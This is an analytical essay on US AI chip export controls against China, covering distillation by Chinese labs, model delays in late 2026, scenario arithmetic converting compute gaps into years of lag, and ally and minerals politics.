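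Epoch AI's essay concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation might reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. With a threefold reduction, the company in the earlier example would be six or seven months behind instead of twelve. That is close to the measured lag, but several other combinations of numbers would fit it equally well.

American companies say Chinese labs are distilling their models on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer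 tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said distillation was not the only explanation for Chinese progress.

The accusers are competitors, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they helped. The help could still be significant, since developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But reasoning models also need long training by trial and error on their own answers, which distillation can't fully replace.

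If distillation explains much of the short lag, the lag depends partly on American companies continuing to release strong models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish Chinese developers' homegrown abilities from those derived from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. A developer that relies on the outputs of American models can stay a few months behind indefinitely without being able to take the lead.

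### Shortages in serving users

A company can train a model on a few thousand chips, but serving it to millions of people takes far more. The chip shortage has been easier to see in limits on service than in test scores. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek suspended sales of usage credit to developers for nearly three weeks because it lacked server capacity. In January 2026, Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level for the same reason, and in February it raised the price by at least 30%.

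Such episodes are weak evidence about the controls because a company whose product suddenly becomes popular can run short of chips in any country. Anthropic, for example, introduced weekly limits for its heaviest users in 2025. But unlike a Chinese company, an American one can order more of Nvidia's best chips and wait for them.

Chip scarcity hasn't generally made Chinese models expensive. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Efficient models let DeepSeek charge little for each answer even if it can't produce as many as customers want.

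### The delays of November 2026

In late November, several Chinese companies were reported to be behind schedule. The new US rule on rented chips was making their work harder, as were the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had added against distillation.

| Company | What has happened | What people expect |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Missed its November target for GLM-5.5 | Release in early 2027 or later |
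| Moonshot | Slower work; began distilling Google's and Meta's models | Kimi K4 around mid-2027 if it loses all its chips abroad |
| Tencent | Said its next model would be late | Slower development |
| Alibaba | Said it would train its next model on Chinese chips | Slower cloud growth until 2028 |

The account of Z.ai and Moonshot comes from a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source said safeguards against distillation were partly why Z.ai missed its target date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai had then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same source said the chip rule could delay its release into 2027.

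EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) relays a report that Z.ai delayed a model due in November because of the latest restrictions. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because they took effect on November 19, when the model should already have been most of the way through training. Z.ai has also started using a data centre with Chinese chips, which the restrictions don't cover. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models three or four times as large.

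Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that such chips were decisive for Kimi K3. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that this interval could stretch to a year or more, but only if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power. The company is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, which would help only below the rule's threshold or with a licence. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The safeguards have already slowed its work, according to a person familiar with the company.

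If K4 slips to mid-2027 and no earlier version closes the gap, Moonshot would take more than a year from Mythos Preview's launch to match it, rather than the roughly nine months scaling01 projected.

Tencent and Alibaba spoke on the record, so their statements are stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts. But neither company separates the effect of the November rule from that of Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments or Beijing's own import limits. A company whose model is late also has good reason to blame Washington rather than its own engineers. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint attributes the slowdown to the chip controls, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg broadcast.

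By early December, the safeguards had reportedly delayed work at two companies, while most of the damage attributed to the chip rule was still only predicted. If Google and Meta added similar safeguards to their models, Moonshot would have fewer substitutes.

### Cheap services on Chinese chips

Chinese analysts mostly accept that the controls will hold back the best models, but some think this matters less than Americans believe. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), telecoms expert Xiang Ligang says the gap between the two countries' best models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. But he expects China to match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official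 estimate.

Huawei's and Cambricon's chips are best at running models, and developers can already run DeepSeek V4 Pro on several Ascend systems. Ma Jihua, another analyst, thinks Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments will speed up the move to Chinese chips, because companies that had planned to serve users with H200s now need an alternative. Tao's article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look bearable, but Sun also thinks Chinese chips can handle some of the work of running models.

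Chip supply is the harder constraint, because Huawei's Ascends are already scarce and companies that lose their foreign clusters will want them for training as well.

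## The argument that controls buy time

Many defenders of the controls now hope for results like Z.ai's late model and Moonshot's trouble with its foreign clusters. They expect China to get advanced AI eventually, but later than it would without the controls, and they think the United States can do something valuable in the meantime.

One reason for the modest aim is that AI keeps getting cheaper to build. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the analyst Lennart Heim says that "any given capability becomes easier to access over time". Chip controls can therefore delay China's progress to a given capability, but they probably can't prevent it.

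Many critics accept that the controls buy time. Rostoum, in *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, writes that controls "may buy time, but they cannot stop the tide". The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says that US policies have "undoubtedly bought time", but that they have also led to a parallel Chinese industry that no longer needs the West. The disagreement is over how much time the controls buy, how valuable that time is and how much harm the controls do.

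### The five premises

Call this the controls-as-clock argument. It judges the controls by the length of the delay and by what the United States does with it, and it has five premises:

1. The controls widen the compute gap between American and Chinese firms.
2. A wider gap makes advanced Chinese AI arrive later.
3. The delay falls in a period when being ahead matters unusually much.
4. The United States uses the time well.
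5. The controls don't bring forward China's independence in chips by more than they delay it.

Biden officials and people at Anthropic have defended most of these claims, though seldom all together. On the compute gap, David Feith writes for the Hudson Institute that China's best AI chips are "falling further behind" America's, and gives the controls much of the credit. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had worked on the controls in the Biden White House, testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap, and that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough.

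Sullivan said in 2025 that the controls give America "a distinct advantage at the frontier", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He didn't say how many months or years this sets China back. An unnamed official gave the Financial Times a range of six to 18 months and added that "every minute counts", as quoted in Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

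The argument gets its urgency from the idea of a critical period. Chhabra says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that China already has the engineers, the power and the money, so "it's just about the hardware, and it's for this window". TIME describes a belief among some US officials that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, will gain a decisive advantage. But not everyone behind the controls relied on this belief. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, calls them "a long-overdue policy independent of AGI considerations" in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

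As for using the time, Sullivan presented export controls in 2022 as part of a larger strategy that included alliances, skilled immigration and the $52 billion CHIPS Act for American chip factories and research. Anthropic says there is "little evidence" that China's efforts to become self-sufficient will challenge the American and allied lead.

Anthropic and Nvidia, which has argued hardest on the other side, both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

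### Turning the gap into years

An equivalent way to convert a compute gap into time uses steady yearly growth instead of the doubling time:

lag in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a sixfold gap is a lag of 1.79 ÷ 0.92, or 2.0 years, and a twelvefold gap is a lag of 2.48 ÷ 0.92, or 2.7 years. Doubling the gap adds only nine months because computing power doubles in that time.

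Disagreements about the size of the gap therefore matter less than they seem to. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3 before adjusting for the higher quality of American chips. In Epoch AI's customs data, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of 9, and Anthropic cites a study that gives 11 if Washington tightens the rules. The formula converts these ratios into lags of 1.2 to 2.6 years.

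These are only rough guides, because the growth figure covers new sales, while a developer uses all its working chips. The two would grow at the same rate if growth were steady, but it hasn't been, and old chips wear out.

| Yearly growth | Basis | Lag at a gap of 6 | Lag at a gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | Rough growth of the stock outside China in 2026 | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 2.25 times | Forecast for the world's stock in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
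| 2.5 times | Sales since 2024 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

The two countries' totals may also grow at different rates. "Lag" can then mean either how long ago US firms had what Chinese firms have now, which depends on American growth, or how long Chinese firms will need to reach today's American level, which depends on Chinese growth. The estimates of China's total for the end of 2025 and for October 2026 imply growth of about 1.9 times a year, though they come from different analysts. At that rate, China would need 2.8 years to reach today's American level from a sixfold gap, and the American level would be higher by then.

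The formula also doesn't measure how much of the lag the controls caused. American firms have more money to spend on chips and would have been ahead anyway. Suppose the gap would have been threefold without controls and is sixfold with them. The controls would then account for nine months of the two-year lag.

Chinese AI models trail US models by only four to eight months, because better algorithms and distillation shorten the lag. A two-year estimate based on chips alone overstates the delay.

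### Rhodium Group's two paths

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios allow the same calculation for the rest of the decade. In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies, and the compute gap peaks at 7 in 2027 before narrowing. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences, and the gap doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030, the gap in both scenarios depends on whether China has expanded its own chip production.

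| Policy | Chinese production | Gap in 2030 | China's computing power as a share of America's | Lag at growth of 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | Weak | 5 | 20% | 1.8 years |
| Deals | Strong | 3 | 33% | 1.2 years |
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 17 | 6% | 3.1 years |
| Strict enforcement | Strong | 5 | 20% | 1.8 years |

If the American stock is about the same size in both scenarios, strong Chinese production adds 13 or 14 percentage points to China's share under either policy, and access to American chips adds the same amount. In 2027 Chinese factories can't yet produce that much, so American policy largely determines the gap. By 2030 they might, and the gap in the strict scenario then ranges from 5 to 17. Rhodium Group calls Chinese production "the dominant variable" for those later years.

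Strong production would be very hard to achieve, though. If American computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would be almost 16 times as large in 2030 as in 2027. To narrow the American lead from 12 times to 5 times over the same period, China would have to increase its own computing power about 37-fold, or by a factor of 3.3 each year, with hardly any foreign chips. Even if American computing power only doubled each year, China would need a 19-fold increase. China's factories would have to do this without EUV machines, and possibly without ASML's engineers if the MATCH Act passes.

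The table also limits the claim that strict controls defeat themselves. The critics' best case is that strict enforcement makes Chinese production succeed and deals would make it fail. Even then, the gap in 2030 would be 5 under both policies, and the gap in 2027 would be 12 under strict enforcement and 7 under deals. On these numbers, the controls could backfire only after 2030, or if Chinese factories did even better than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case.

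Supporters of deals can reasonably reply that the two gaps of 5 are not equally secure. Under deals, most of China's computing power in 2030 would come from chips that Washington could cut off in a crisis, and a cutoff would push the gap back towards 17. China would own its chips and the factories that made them if controls were strictly enforced. This argument depends on Beijing letting its companies become that reliant on US-controlled chips, which it refused to do with the H200.

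Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, because Trump's advisers disagree and Washington fears Chinese retaliation. That could be worse than either policy, since Beijing would keep pushing for self-reliance while American controls remained full of gaps.

### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang has made this objection for years, and others in and around the Trump administration share it. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reports that David Sacks blamed overly strict controls for helping Huawei get within two years of American chip design. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* names Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls, which protect it from foreign competition and give it more customers to pay for its research. The Information Technology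 and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has stressed that American chipmakers lose sales that pay for their own research.

China's drive for its own chips began well before the US controls. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. The Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, led to a target of making 70% of the country's chips at home by 2025. Progress was slow. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made 12.7% of the chips the country used in 2011 and 16.7% in 2021.

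The controls probably did add money and urgency to China's chip effort. The fund raised 204 billion yuan for a second phase in October 2019, five months after the Huawei listing, and 344 billion yuan for a third in May 2024, slightly more than the first two together. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Before the controls, a company like SMIC would have resisted such a rule, because foreign machines were better and easy to get.

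A jump in the industry's output is harder to find. Revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, grew by about 45% a year between 2018 and 2022 and at nearly the same pace, about 43% a year, in the two years after the October 2022 rules. The controls may well have helped Naura even so, because the earlier period includes the addition of Huawei and SMIC to the Entity List, and such fast growth is normally harder to sustain as a company gets bigger.

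The share of China's AI computing power that comes from largely domestic hardware is growing fast from a low base, from around 7% to a projected 15% or so in 2026. But Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia's output in 2027 grows to 2.5 times its 2026 level, Huawei's would grow by only a quarter. Huawei has since brought forward its next chips, so the 2027 forecast may be too low, but it would have to be far too low for Huawei to be catching up.

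The objection is much stronger against controls on finished chips than against controls on the machines that make them. When BIS stops Nvidia from selling to Alibaba, Huawei gains a customer and loses nothing. Blocking ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC also gives a Chinese toolmaker a possible customer, but it leaves SMIC unable to make better chips for years. In 2023 and 2024, the United States and its allies tightened limits on chip sales to China while their companies sold it record amounts of chipmaking equipment. This suited Huawei well, because it faced less foreign competition while its Chinese suppliers could still buy foreign machines.

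Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of American chips on China's AI would be "huge, really huge", and who dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's own chip effort. The executive had a strong interest in getting the imports. But if imports would not slow that effort, selling chips does not keep China dependent on American suppliers, and export controls do little to speed up its development of alternatives.

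The controls have hurt American companies. Lawfare reports that Federal Reserve researchers found the controls had reduced US firms' market value by more than $150 billion, and that Chinese customers had switched to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. Lawfare's contributors add that how much companies spend on research depends on the size of the market they can sell to. The contributors still don't recommend dropping the controls, but want the government to pair them with a more ambitious industrial policy.

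A fall in market value reflects the losses investors expected, which may differ from the firms' actual losses. Toolmakers' sales in China have held up so far, and Nvidia's research doesn't depend on China. So the loss to innovation is more of a future danger, particularly if Congress bars toolmakers from more of the Chinese market.

The Cold War provides a much longer test. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided to copy the System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964. When the copies went into production in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the next generation, so the Soviet Union had become self-reliant in computers, but with machines that were years out of date.

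Nobody can say how much CoCom held back Soviet computing, because central planning would have done so anyway. China is also a far stronger opponent, with competing private companies, a huge market and thousands of engineers who have worked for the world's best chipmakers. But the Soviet case shows that a country can make all its own technology and still fall behind.

### If AI starts to improve itself

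The value of a delay depends heavily on what happens during it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that in 2026 and 2027 the United States and China would both have extremely powerful AI if China obtained millions of chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He thought AI could then help build better AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

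Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors, would make a delay more valuable. Improvements in chips and algorithms together double a developer's effective computing power about every 3.7 months, so a developer six months behind has about a third as much as the leader. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, a developer six months behind would have one sixty-fourth as much.

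A lead in computing power could also make research faster. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the lead in computing power because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Both calculations assume that the follower has to make its own discoveries. Distillation already makes that assumption less realistic, and theft could make it false. Parrack accepts that a rival who stole a finished model or the methods behind it could erase most of the American lead overnight, and says US companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government. Progress could also run into limits that AI researchers can't remove, such as the time it takes to build data centres.

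The case looks quite different if self-improvement is far off or gradual. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* states its argument in its title. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, expected the controls to hold China back for a few years. He was much less sure of their effect if there is no AGI by 2030, since China might be able to build a chip industry in five years. Sullivan replied that advanced chips are useful to a rival's military and intelligence services in any case, so America shouldn't supply them. That reason for controls applies even without a critical period, but it doesn't show that a two-year delay is worth much.

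The timing of the decisive period also affects which controls matter most. Cutting off chips or rentals reduces Chinese developers' computing power within months, while cutting off chipmaking machines mainly reduces the number of chips that factories make several years later. If the decisive period is 2027 and 2028, rules on smuggling and rentals are the most valuable, and most of the harm from Chinese self-reliance comes afterwards. If it is the late 2030s, controls on machines matter far more, and the chip controls of the 2020s may have helped Huawei while achieving little.

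There is now more reason to take the short timetable seriously than when Amodei first made the case. An Anthropic report of June 2026 put the next breakthrough perhaps two years away, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement was starting across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Rhodium Group says that models can't yet build their successors without any human help, but may soon be able to.

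However, the controls have already failed the test that Amodei set in 2025. China had the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s at the end of that year and perhaps 4.6 million by October 2026. China has not caught up, because this computing power is spread over many companies and the largest American developers each have far more than any of them. Amodei also thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Servers worth about $11 billion apparently reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026, although the shipments showed up in customs statistics.

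### What the time has gone on

In 2023, Amodei objected to slowing AI development by asking, "What would you do with the extra time?" The same question applies to slowing AI development in China. The Biden administration's main answer was to build chip factories. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, ran both policies. *US Commerce Secretary* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that she told the Wall Street Journal that export controls were only "speed bumps" and that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". According to Tom's Hardware's *Holding back China's chipmaking progress is a fool's errand*, she said the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls".

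The Act has produced some results. TSMC's factory in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips for customers around the end of 2024, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But American construction is slow. In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, Raimondo complained that official procedures could take three years and that a single lawsuit could hold up a project for five to seven years. A factory delayed that long by a lawsuit would not be finished within a two-year lag.

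According to the summary published with *Ben Buchanan on AI*, Buchanan thinks a lead in computing power "buys the U.S. time, not safety". He thinks the advantage will disappear unless the government expands the electricity supply, adds staff to enforce the controls, and uses more AI in its own agencies. Enforcement has been the weakest of these, as the slow Megaspeed investigation showed.

Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI becomes dangerously capable would allow researchers to make it much safer, and proposes that companies slow down while the United States keeps its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports both coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". This gives the controls a more definite purpose than Sullivan's open-ended lead, because a country that is well ahead has time to be careful.

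A US slowdown of a year or two, however, would use up more than the current lead in models. It would need either the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure or an agreement that China slow down as well. Parrack thinks the problem is smaller than it looks because American companies would keep their computing power. By the 3.5-to-1 estimate, a US company could match a Chinese rival's research speed with less than 30% of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

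The argument that controls buy time seems arithmetically right if the Chinese company really has to do its own research. But it depends on American companies leaving much of their advantage unused while they compete with one another. So far they have mostly used the time to race. The lead over China may have removed one excuse for racing without changing the commercial reasons for it.

An agreement with Beijing would be the safer way to slow down, but the controls make one harder to reach. In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. Anthropic takes the opposite view of negotiation, saying that safety talks have the best prospects when America is far ahead. Beijing might bargain more seriously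 if it were behind, but it might also suspect that a proposal to slow down was another way to keep it behind.

### Allies and minerals

CoCom's history is least encouraging about allies. Mastanduno (2025) finds in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom had better conditions for cooperation than today's controls do and was still "rife with tensions and jealousies". In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore him, and he gave up within months. Five years later Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had secretly sold the Soviet navy machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

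During the Cold War, Western Europe and Japan faced a Soviet military threat and sold the Soviet Union little high technology, whereas the Dutch toolmaker ASML now gets about a third of its revenue from China. There is also no equivalent for China of CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. Washington therefore has to persuade each government separately or apply US law to foreign companies, as the MATCH Act would. Mastanduno expects conflicts with partners to return as the controls expand.

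The controls have expanded. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that they began as protection for a few military technologies and have spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, recommend persuading allies to cooperate instead of forcing them. Persuasion is slower, and Chinese factories stockpiled machines during earlier delays, but allies that choose to cooperate are more likely to enforce the rules.

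Inconsistent US policy adds to the difficulty. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the mixture of looser rules from the president and tighter ones from Congress "the worst of both worlds", because companies and governments in the supply chain can't plan around it. A Dutch minister who accepts a loss for ASML on security grounds will struggle to explain why Nvidia may sell H200s to Tencent.

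China has retaliated mainly through minerals. It produces about 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips and radars, and began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, which is small compared with the AI industry's investments.

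Rare earths have given China far more leverage, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need the magnets made from them. Beijing restricted several in April 2025, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, and within months had used the restrictions to regain access to American chip-design software. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to listed companies' affiliates, China announced controls on foreign goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much like America's foreign direct product rule. The two governments suspended both measures in November.

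The direct damage from these episodes was modest, but they made the controls less durable. The controls can delay China by two or three years only if they stay in force for at least that long, and Beijing has found that it can get some of them lifted in weeks. China will keep this leverage until the United States and its allies develop other sources of magnets, which will take years.
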